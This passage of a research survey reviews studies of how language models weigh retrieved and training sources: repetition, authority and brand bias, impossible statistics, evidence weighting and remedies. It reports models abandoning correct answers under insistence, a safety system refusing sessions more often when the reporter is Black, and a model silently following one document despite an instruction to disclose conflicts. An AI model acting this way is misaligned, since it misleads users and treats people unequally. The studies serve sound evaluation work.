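Models also supply the grades that classifiers learn to imitate and some of the reference documents. The reference set for DCLM, a leading open dataset, combined explanations from a Reddit forum with OpenHermes, a collection of model-written answers. MiniCPM4's developers included model-written textbook material among their good examples. A high score may therefore partly mean that a page resembles model-written text. Using such scores to approve model-written text is a little circular, like Roxanne's use of her fuel gauge to confirm its own readings.

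A curator who deliberately adds model-written text to training data knows where it came from, but web pages written by models often carry no sign of their origin. Suppose a model learns from a bus driver's report that a bridge is closed, and people use the model to write a hundred differently worded pages about local traffic that repeat the claim. Deduplication doesn't remove these pages because their wording differs, so the next model is trained on 101 reports that rest on one observation.

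A model-written page can still add evidence if someone checked it. For example, a person who asks a model for a traffic notice about a bridge, then visits the bridge before publishing, adds a new observation. The page might look identical if they had published the notice unread, and a web crawl doesn't record whether anyone checked.

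## How do language models weigh the sources they retrieve?

Retrieved text usually comes with its source's name or web address, so a model could weigh each document by how reliable its source is. If a council that is right 90% of the time says a bridge is closed, and a forum member who is right 75% of the time says it is open, a reader with no prior view should be 75% confident that it is closed.

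Early tests suggested that models did little to weigh the credibility of their sources. In 2024, Wan and colleagues found that when web pages conflicted, models mostly followed the page most relevant to the question and largely ignored signs of credibility such as scientific references. Newer experiments often keep the text the same and change only its source.

### Institutions and repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers wrote 7,440 conflicts about invented people, buildings and events, so no model could have learned the answers in training. In each conflict, two tables gave different values for one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers measured how far the model's answer probabilities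 moved when they attributed the tables to invented sources. They showed every pair in both orders because models often favour an option for its position.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. In the overall ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

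This ranking is a reasonable starting point when a reader knows nothing else about the sources, but repetition could reverse it. Schuster and colleagues set one government agency against social media users in three ways. The last column of the table shows how far an ideal reader's belief would shift if the agency were right 90% of the time and each user were independently right 75% of the time.

| Support for the social media answer | Average movement towards it | Ideal movement |
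|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 34 points | 25 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points | 25 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30 points | 0 points |

The models evidently responded to how many copies of the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people supported it.

Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 3 4B, the student, using an unchanged copy as its teacher. The teacher was given a conflict without repetition, while the student was given the same conflict with one table repeated. Training pushed the student's answer probabilities towards the teacher's. A smaller part of the training score penalised changes to the student's answers when nothing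 was repeated.

Together, the training and a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, in conflicts between a government agency and a table with no named source. The model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the remedy also worked on new kinds of source. However, the training preserves the teacher's preferences, including mistaken ones. It also made the model treat two users with separate tables more like two users sharing one table, so it may have reduced the weight of real agreement too.

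### Reliability and popularity

Telling a careful newspaper from a careless one is harder than telling a government agency from a social media user. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, July 2026) tested 13 models on the harder task, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in nearly 670,000 trials.

The researchers asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a real news site gave a different or matching figure, and asked for an updated answer. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The site was one of 132 that already had a reliability rating.

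When the same claim came from two sites, models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across all trials, the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The correlation with popularity was about twice as large, but both were so small that the site's name made almost no difference.

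The models were not much better at judging the claims themselves. A model with a wrong answer moved towards the truth in 21% of trials and further from it in 22%, and in another 8% a model gave up a correct answer. Most of the claims were false by design, so these figures don't measure how often retrieval makes real answers worse. But GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when it was shown a false claim, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept only 53%.

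These results seem to conflict with the strong preferences Schuster and colleagues found. One likely reason is that their models had to choose between two claims about invented facts, so the source was the only relevant difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues' models already had an opinion and saw one claim at a time, always from a news site. A model can prefer a government agency to an anonymous account without distinguishing one newspaper from another.

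When the researchers asked models to rate a site before answering, the ratings were partly accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the existing ones. Changes in the models' answers then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the existing ratings. So asking for a rating made the models use it when answering, but errors in their ratings limited the benefit.

Models kept more correct answers when told to check their first answer before changing it. When told to combine the evidence as a Bayesian would, they became more sensitive to reliability, but they also changed their answers too readily and abandoned more correct ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to retrieval systems. The instructions require few resources, though they increased sensitivity to reliability only slightly.

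A retrieval system can also use a model's ratings to decide which documents to keep. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well five open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, judged the authority of 10,000 websites, using PageRank as the standard. Qwen3-32B's ratings correlated with PageRank at 0.75 when the model was given only the sites' names. Giving models the text of the pages usually made their rankings worse, perhaps because polished writing affected their ratings.

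Yao and colleagues then gave the models 120 yes-or-no questions, each with ten web pages from a mix of high- and low-PageRank sites. With all ten pages, Qwen3-14B answered 58% correctly, not much better than guessing. It answered 77% correctly with only the page from the site it rated most authoritative, and 52% with only the page it rated most relevant. Well-linked sites may be more accurate than most on medicine and current affairs, the subjects of many of these questions, although Google's researchers showed with gossip sites that PageRank does not measure accuracy.

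### Track records and stated expertise

Models make better use of a track record if the prompt contains it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) describes an invented village where two people forecast the river's level every week. A log showed that one had been right 18 times out of 20 and the other 10. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged new claims, each endorsed by one of the two forecasters.

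A learner starting from the Beta(2, 1) distribution used earlier would expect the two forecasters to be right 87% and 52% of the time. If the river is as likely to be high as low, the learner's credence in a forecast should be about 35 percentage points higher when it comes from the better forecaster. The models' actual differences ranged from 16 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 41 for Qwen3.5-27B, with GPT-5 at 19 and Sonnet 4.5 at 38. So all the models used the record, and some used it about as much as they should.

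The models were less careful about the limits of a forecaster's record. Five of the six gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more credence on hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in goat pens had caused a fever. DeepSeek-V3 gave the record about as much weight on these causes as on the river, although someone can be good at forecasting floods and know nothing about fevers. The record made a difference of at most 6 points when the forecasters blamed spirits, explanations the models had found very unlikely from the start.

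A job title is often the only evidence of a source's reliability. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, with a line saying that someone endorsed a certain answer. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly with no endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did. A physician's endorsement of the correct answer raised it by 38 points. Models also often became more confident in wrong answers that experts endorsed.

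Under Bayes' rule, a model should give a physician more weight than a student, although Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias. A model that is right 54% of the time would usually do better to follow a physician who is right 80% of the time. The experiment included as many wrong endorsements as right ones, but the model saw each separately and could not discover this. The greater danger is that anyone can falsely attribute a wrong claim to a physician.

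The researchers also tried to make models less deferential by subtracting a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished expert from amateur writing. This improved answers when an expert was wrong, but less deferential models might also benefit less when an expert is right.

### Familiar names

Real sources have reputations that a model can learn in training. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied how these reputations affect 12 AI agents that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The agents included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and handled 4,822 requests. The researchers compared search results that met the same requirements and rotated their order so that each appeared in every position.

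Every agent preferred some sites and avoided others. For example, ten of them preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. The researchers also compared pairs in which one item met every requirement the other met, plus one more. When agents chose just one item from a pair, they chose the worse one 68% of the time if it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site, 2% of the time if the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time if the agent had no clear preference between the sites.

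Some of this could come from differences in the pages that the researchers' requirements didn't capture. To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues took pairs of equally good items and swapped the site names shown beside them. All 12 models chose the same item more often when it was shown with a preferred site's name. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was 27 percentage points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers.

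A site's name can be useful evidence. If a request sets a maximum price and the search result doesn't list the product's price, a shop's reputation for low prices is a reason to choose it. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products, the preference for one shop over the other weakened in all five models tested. But they still chose the preferred shop's product between 59% and 94% of the time, which a missing price could no longer explain.

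The preference may come partly from training. Song and colleagues trained three smaller models to choose the better of two products, using invented shop names. When one shop sold the better product in 80% of the examples, the models later chose its product 70% to 75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. Balancing the examples removed an existing preference for Amazon. Telling models that a shop's address was unrelated to price barely reduced the preference. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap did reduce it, but only by replacing one assumption with another that might be false.

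*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences among news outlets in 12 mostly small models, including GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers used 3,855 news events, each with an article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices tended to follow the names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

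Some of the models' preferences were sensible. With a paper's content held constant, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health research but only 19% of the time for computer vision. But they didn't always recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it saw the full name and 53% when it saw its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such weaknesses.

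### Statistics that cannot be right

A source can also gain influence by presenting its evidence in a professional style. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, June 2026) describes more than a million trials in which models read a workplace conversation and estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company had kept. Each conversation included four sources, and the main results concern those in which one analyst disagreed with everyone else. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

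The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others).

If the others average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model answers 60%, the analyst's influence is (82 − 60)/(82 − 49), or 0.67. A value of 0 means the model gave the others' average, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure.

In some trials, the analyst's statistics were impossible. One analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual margin is

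1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400),

or about 1.7 percentage points on either side, so the reported interval was more than 50 times too narrow. An ideal reader should trust this analyst less than one who gave no statistics, because the interval suggests carelessness or fraud.

On average, the models instead gave the analyst more influence when the description of the analyst's method included impossible statistics. The increase was 74% as large as the increase from valid statistics. For example, if valid statistics raised influence from 0.40 to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.55. Yet when the models reviewed the customer claim alone, they identified the exact flaw at least 95% of the time.

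The 74% combines three subjects, and the models were much worse at spotting the flaw in the marketing example. The false figure there was a p-value too small for the study's design, and no model identified it more than 23% of the time, even in isolation. Those trials are therefore weak evidence about whether models use what they know.

On the customer question, the strongest models did better than one would expect from the 74% figure. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of all four sources' influence. For Opus 4.5, the share was 60% without statistics, 72% with valid ones and 60% with impossible ones. The impossible interval also added almost nothing to the analyst's influence on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but didn't reduce it.

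The public health example is stronger evidence for Pradhan and Goley's conclusion. Opus 4.5 identified an implausibly high correlation 96% of the time in isolation. In conversation, however, the analyst's share of influence was 84% with that correlation and 75% with a valid one. Models sometimes identified a problem but still relied on the analyst. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 called the customer interval suspicious, then gave an estimate close to the analyst's.

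The researchers also gave the models a checklist naming the exact statistical errors to look for. This made the test easier than ordinary use, since nobody using a model would know the errors beforehand. The table shows the analyst's influence with and without the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics | With checklist | Valid statistics | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
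| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced general suspicion, because the models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. They suggest that models respond to whether a text sounds like competent analysis and don't check whether its numbers are possible, so a warning about bad statistics would make all statistics less persuasive. They found support for this inside Qwen and OLMo, where a signal that distinguished possible from impossible numbers was clear when the models read a claim alone but fell almost to chance in conversation, while a signal for methods that looked sound remained.

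This explanation seems only partly right. The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in every model, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid ones. In the two models whose internal signals the researchers examined, the checklist increased trust in both kinds of statistics instead of making the models suspicious.

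### The same evidence in different forms

A retrieved document might list observations, summarise them or just state a conclusion. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models give these forms the same weight. They put coin tosses directly in the prompt instead of using retrieved documents, because tosses have an exact Bayesian answer.

A Bayesian who starts from Beta(1, 1), which makes every possible bias of the coin equally likely, should give heads a probability of 0.5 both after one head in two tosses and after 32 heads in 64. But if the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, that probability should rise to 0.70 in the first case and only 0.55 in the second. The researchers could therefore work out how much evidence a model's belief was worth by seeing how far new tosses moved it. They calculated this weight as

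w = m × a/S,

where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it depends on the new proportion. For an ideal reader, w equals the number of old tosses.

Nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters treated 64 coin tosses as equivalent to between 20 and 53 tosses when the prompt listed every toss, and to between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. Some models gave the totals too much weight and others too little, so no single correction would work for all of them. Suppose a model has seen 32 heads in 64 tosses and then sees 12 in 16. If it counts the first 64 tosses as 20, its estimate of the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to about 0.61, but if it counts them as 151, the estimate rises only to about 0.52.

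The researchers also gave models a report of the coin's probability of heads from a source whose past reports had been right 95% or 55% of the time. An ideal reader would discount the less reliable source and abandon either report if enough tosses contradicted it. Of the six models given the fullest tests, only Qwen3-32B did both. Asking about the next toss instead of the next hundred cut the weight of the reported figure by a factor of 3 to 29 in five models. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, ignored new toss results when asked about the next hundred tosses but used them when asked about the next one.

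Having the models reason in writing largely solved the problem for both the record and the summary. When three of the models wrote down the old and new totals before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. A system that shortens retrieved documents should therefore keep the number of observations, but Li and colleagues show that the model must also calculate with that number.

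### Whose reports count

Documents often describe the people they quote. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such descriptions affect whether a model uses someone's report. It uses the two-urn task described earlier, with a reporter who drew a chip and announced its colour, truthfully 80% of the time. The prompt didn't give this figure, so the model had to state its own estimate of the reporter's reliability.

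If 70% of the chips in one urn are red and 30% in the other, this reporter's saying "red" should have a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. If the model estimates the reporter's reliability at 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the report gives it no evidence about which urn the chip came from. Models often gave exactly 0.5 and almost never a figure slightly above it, so the researchers treated 0.5 as a decision not to assess the reporter.

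One study ran 6,600 sessions with models from OpenAI and Anthropic at different levels of reasoning effort, changing only the reporter's description. The largest difference was in GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort, which ignored reporters described as Black 46% of the time and those described as white 9% of the time. When it did assess them, it rated the reliability of Black reporters at 0.85 on average and white reporters at 0.81. With each ignored report counted as 0.5, the averages were 0.69 for Black reporters and 0.78 for white reporters. An audit that left out the answers of 0.5 would have found that the model slightly favoured Black reporters.

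Not all models followed this pattern. GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort ignored white reporters 47% of the time and Black reporters 35% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never ignored anyone and rated Black reporters 3 to 5 percentage points more reliable. Even irrelevant descriptions, such as "left-handed", made models more likely to ignore a report than the label "another participant" alone did.

Arnold and colleagues think Luna's behaviour is a side effect of training models not to judge people by race. Luna often wrote that it would not use the reporter's race, then rated the reporter's reliability at 0.5 because it had no other information about them. But an impartial model would give every stranger the same starting trust.

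Instructions made Luna worse at weighing reports. At low effort, it ignored 34% of Black reporters and 13% of white reporters. Warning it that reports were sometimes inaccurate raised those rates to 72% and 37%. When the researchers told it to treat the description of the reporter as irrelevant, it ignored between 63% and 93% of reporters in every group, including those with no description.

Arnold and colleagues had more success when they let models build up a track record. Over 12 rounds, they scored each stated reliability by its squared error and showed the model the actual chip after every report. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white reporters with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. Scoring alone was not enough, since Luna at low effort ignored nearly every reporter when it wasn't shown the chips. Most retrieval systems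 would struggle to use this remedy because they rarely get prompt feedback on whether a document was right.

### Would the strongest models do the same?

The repetition effect is the finding least certain to hold for the strongest current models. Schuster and colleagues tested open models from 2024 and 2025 and read their answer probabilities directly, without letting them reason in writing. A strong reasoning model should easily recognise two identical tables from one user as one report. Recognising that two differently worded articles are based on the same press release is harder, and the experiment didn't test that.

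Errors in weighing different forms of evidence also look likely to shrink, though they haven't disappeared. Li and colleagues ran a shorter version of their test on three recent commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses close to their proper weight, whether they saw a summary or the full record. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full record.

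There is less reason to expect improvement in judging news sites. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' comparisons, larger and newer models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at distinguishing reliable sites. GPT-5 had the best score for truth, yet its correlation with reliability was 0.03, while the older GPT-4o's was 0.06. A model can often reason about whether a figure is plausible, but it needs some knowledge of an obscure local newspaper to judge it. GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, so later models could still be better.

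Preferences for familiar brands will probably last longer. Song and colleagues found them in models released in 2026, and newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones. Most of the commercial models they tested were small or fast versions, so the size of the effect in the largest models is unknown.

Differences by race seem to depend more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable it is. More reasoning widened the gap between how often GPT-5.6 Luna ignored Black reporters and white reporters from 21 to 39 percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1's safety system refused 54% of all sessions before the model could answer, so some reports never reached the model. It refused 66% of sessions with a Black reporter and 41% of those with a white one.

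## How can a model be made to weigh retrieved sources better?

A retrieval system can take a source's reliability into account when choosing which documents the model sees. Such systems usually rank documents by how similar their content is to the question. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's similarity score by a reliability score for its type of source. The reliability scores ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for governments down to 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for text written by AI.

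Suppose an AI-written post has a similarity of 0.90 to a question about a vaccine, and a government page has a similarity of 0.75. The post would normally rank first. After the multiplication, it scores 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27, while the government page scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

The researchers tested this with ten questions and 120 health documents, including ten they had written to contain false or misleading claims. The share of relevant documents in the top five results, meaning those on the right topic, rose from 48% to 72%. The share of planted documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and for two questions it rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing harmless documents on other topics.

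The penalty is weak when a subject has few good documents. A planted post with a similarity of 0.8 and a reliability score of 0.4 gets 0.32. That ranks it above a peer-reviewed article on a neighbouring subject with a similarity of 0.33, if the article's reliability score is below about 0.97.

Multiplying a document's similarity to the question by its reliability score is not a Bayesian update. Similarity measures what a document is about, so a page calling a vaccine safe can be just as similar to the question as a page calling it dangerous. If similarity were the probability that a document addresses the question, and the score were the probability that it is accurate, their product could be the probability that both are true. That would be a sensible basis for choosing what to read, but not for deciding how far to believe it. A source that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions has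 a likelihood ratio of 1 and should get no weight, but a score of 0.5 only halves the product. Once a document reaches the top five, its score has no further effect, because the score isn't passed to the model.

Fixed scores by source type treat careful and careless sources of the same type alike, as do the category weights that curators give to training text. A government also gets 0.90 whether it is describing vaccine doses or its own record. Anyone who can label a misleading page as peer-reviewed avoids the penalty. *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes having a language model score each document from 0 to 10 instead. This allows for differences within a type, but it relies on models' assessments of sources, which were only partly accurate when Ashkinaze and colleagues tested them on news sites.

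### Letting the sources check each other

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability from how often sources agree. Like Dawid and Skene, they estimate the answers and the sources' reliability in turn, but with a simpler weighted vote that starts from equal weights. A language model answers a set of factual questions using one source's documents at a time, or answers "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. A source's estimated reliability, w, is the share of its answers that matched the winning answer, leaving out questions it couldn't answer. With N sources, its weight in the next vote is

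v = Nw − 1.

If there are N possible answers, a source that guesses is right 1/N of the time and gets a weight of zero.

One test question asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A majority vote would have chosen 2018, but the system weighted the sources by their estimated reliability and chose 2017, which was correct. The two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights were 0.56 and 0.92, for a total of 1.48. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34.

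Compared with Bayes' rule, the formula gives too little weight to a source that is almost never wrong, which can change the result. Suppose there are six equally likely answers, and a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of the five wrong ones. Two sources that are each right 75% of the time give one answer, and a source that is right 99% of the time gives another. With N at 6, the pair's answer wins with a total weight of 7.0 to 4.94. By Bayes' rule, the single source's answer is 2.2 times as probable as the pair's.

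Consulting every source means processing a lot of text, so the finished system starts with the most reliable source and works down until it has found four with relevant information. In a simulation with 1,000 sources and GPT-4o-mini, this processed 99% less text than consulting every source, with an accuracy of 76.8% compared with 78.0%.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X, using Google News to check their claims. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, while fact-checking gave 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. The politicians' claims came from a fact-checking site, so the news search may have returned articles that had already checked them. The method would have less evidence to use on specialised subjects, and sources that copy each other could mislead it, as they misled earlier methods based on agreement. If someone hacked a reliable source, it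 would also keep its high weight until the next update.

### When the documents contradict the model

Reranking and voting leave out what the model already knows. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) argue that choosing between the documents and the model's memory requires both a prior for how often the documents are right and evidence about the particular question. Most existing methods instead follow a fixed rule, such as always preferring the documents.

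They tested these rules by asking the same questions with correct and incorrect documents. Each method's score was its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the documents or let the model choose scored 64 to 72 with correct documents and −57 to −74 with incorrect ones. A method that scores 70 and −65 would average 36 if three quarters of the documents were correct, and −31 if only a quarter were.

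AdaCAD gives retrieved documents more weight the more they change the model's predictions. But a large change shows only that the documents and the model disagree, not which is right. When Llama 3.1 8B read incorrect documents, AdaCAD gave them nearly the same average weight whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer without documents, incorrect documents led to a wrong answer 70% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20% with an ordinary prompt.

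Pham and Tran instead have the model write notes on what it knows, and repeat this six times to see which notes it produces consistently. A small classifier then gives each candidate answer a probability. The classifier learned from data in which the documents were right a quarter of the time, so a user who expects a different share, π, adjusts the odds of any answer that came from the documents:

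new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [0.25/0.75].

Suppose the classifier gives such an answer a probability of 0.4. If the user expects the documents to be right 75% of the time, the odds rise from 2/3 to 6, which is a probability of 0.86. If the user expects them to be right 10% of the time, the probability falls to 0.18. The system gives its most probable answer if that answer's probability is above 0.5, and otherwise gives none.

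On the researchers' own test, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best other method, and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 27.5. It did less well elsewhere. On a second set of questions, the classifier gave Llama's answers an average probability of 0.49 of being right, but only 18% were. On questions about housing law, which Qwen usually got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. Someone must also supply π, which is unknown for a new collection of documents, as it was for the newcomer at the bridge.

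### Teaching a model when to change its answer

Training can change how a model responds to a source that contradicts it, but it can easily teach the wrong lesson. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. In some pairs, the better response kept the model's answer when someone merely insisted it was wrong. In others, the better response changed the answer when a source offered testimony. The marking did not depend on whether the source was reliable.

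As the researchers gave more weight to changing answers during training, the model's acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0.00 to 0.97, while its rejection of sources that were right only half the time fell from 0.85 to 0.00. They could make the model reject most sources or accept nearly all of them, but no setting made it good at telling the two kinds apart. Before training, it had scored 0.67 on acceptance and 0.52 on rejection, so the training had reduced its existing ability to distinguish them.

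The remedy was to train on cases that stated the source's reliability. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model has confidence p in its own. If a source that is right with probability r gives the other answer, the odds of the model's answer become

[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − r)/r].

These odds are below 1 exactly when r is greater than p. For example, a source that is right 75% of the time should change the model's answer if p is 0.7, because confidence in that answer falls to 0.44. If p is 0.8, confidence falls only to 0.57, so the model should keep its answer.

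After this training, the model made the right choice 84% of the time, up from 64%, and it required a more reliable source when it was more confident. It still accepted the source slightly too rarely, usually only when r exceeded p by about 0.1, and it handled reliability written as a percentage but not as "3 of 4 comparable cases". Putting the rule in a prompt instead achieved 72%. Training the model only to imitate the correct responses achieved 50%, so it seems to have needed worse responses to compare them with.

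The training made the model more likely to accept a source's claims about its own reliability, which is much what Reid warned against. In one test, an independent audit gave a source's true reliability, and the source then claimed a different figure. The model followed the audit 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A source that is right half the time could change the model's answer just by claiming to be right 95% of the time. Yang and Yeung suggest adding training cases where the claim and the audit conflict, but they haven't tested this.

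Instructions can also make a model more stubborn without making it more discerning. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, had simulated users argue with seven models, pushing them towards the right answer on questions they had got wrong and towards a wrong answer on questions they had got right. They measured discrimination as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is how often a model gives in to a user who is right, F is how often it gives in to one who is wrong, and z converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. A model with rates of 90% and 60% has a d′ of about 1.0, and so does one with rates of 50% and 15%. The first gives in far more often, but both are equally good at telling correction from manipulation.

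GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did best, at 1.5 to 1.8. Citing a textbook that the model couldn't look up made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at discriminating. The researchers then told three of the models to change an answer only if checkable evidence or a second look at the question supported the change. When users claimed authority, Llama 3.3 70B's acceptance of wrong corrections fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of valid ones also fell, from 99% to 38%. Of the three models, only Llama got better at discriminating.

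### Teaching a model to recognise copies

To counter the effect of repetition, Schuster and colleagues taught a model to disregard a repeated table. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tried to teach models to ignore relayed reports while still learning from new ones. Each prompt gave a yes-or-no question, the sources' track records and a set of reports, with links showing which reports came from which. Training used several versions of each case. It penalised the models for changing their answer when a version added only relayed reports, and for changing it by more or less than the Bayesian amount when a version added a new observation.

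The comparison models learned the correct probabilities for individual versions, without these rules connecting them. After eight relays of existing evidence, the comparison version of Qwen3-4B had changed its log-odds by 1.01 on average, enough to move a credence from 0.5 to 0.73. With the new training, the average change was 0.09, or from 0.5 to 0.52, a reduction of 91%. The reduction for Phi-4-mini was 89%.

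These models did not achieve this by ignoring all reports, as their errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% to 44%. The researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and content, one a relay and the other a new measurement. The difference between Qwen's responses to the two reports was only about 3% of the proper size in the comparison version and 78% in the trained version.

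The links in these prompts were always present and correct, but web pages often don't state where they got a claim. A retrieval system could recover some of the links from press agency credits or shared mistakes, and a model trained in this way could then use them. The model would presumably still be fooled by a page that falsely described a copied claim as its own measurement. Huang and colleagues haven't tested the method on larger models or realistic documents.

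### Declining to answer

Sometimes the evidence doesn't justify any answer. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and no answer scores 0, then an answer with probability q of being right scores 2q − 1 on average, so a system should answer only if q is above 0.5. This is Pham and Tran's rule, and on their own test it scored 3.0 to 5.9 points more than always answering. If a wrong answer loses k points, the threshold becomes k/(1 + k). For example, if a medical system's mistakes are four times as bad as its right answers are good, it should be at least 80% confident before it answers.

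Accuracy figures for systems that can decline to answer mean little without coverage, which *SURE-RAG* (2026) defines as the share of questions a system answers. A system can look very accurate by answering only the easiest tenth of the questions. *SURE-RAG* also distinguishes documents that contradict an answer from documents that don't give it enough support, and it counts an unresolved conflict between documents as insufficient support.

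Models are worse at declining to answer when the documents are misleading than when they are missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them to decline when unsure helped, but they rarely did so when a fluent, relevant page supported a wrong answer, probably because such a page looks like sufficient evidence. Reasoning step by step added little. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with contradictory documents in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), where it noticed every contradiction and declined to answer, but it also declined questions it could have answered.

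### Showing the disagreement

A system can also report that its sources disagree, but models seldom do this unprompted. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models read about 1,000 words containing two conflicting answers to a question, and almost always gave one without mentioning the other. The prompt limited the answer to a name. Removing that limit helped, but the models still missed most of the conflicts.

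Telling a model to disclose conflicts between sources doesn't guarantee that it will, either. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, told a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, to describe any conflict between two documents before answering, and it did so only 35% of the time. Given one document that dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and another that dated it to 1989, it answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict. The researchers found one pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked which document it would follow and a separate, weaker one that tracked whether it would mention the conflict. Adjusting the model's activity while it answered made it acknowledge the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where the instruction had failed. A monitor could in principle use the first pattern to detect when a model has followed one document without disclosing the conflict.

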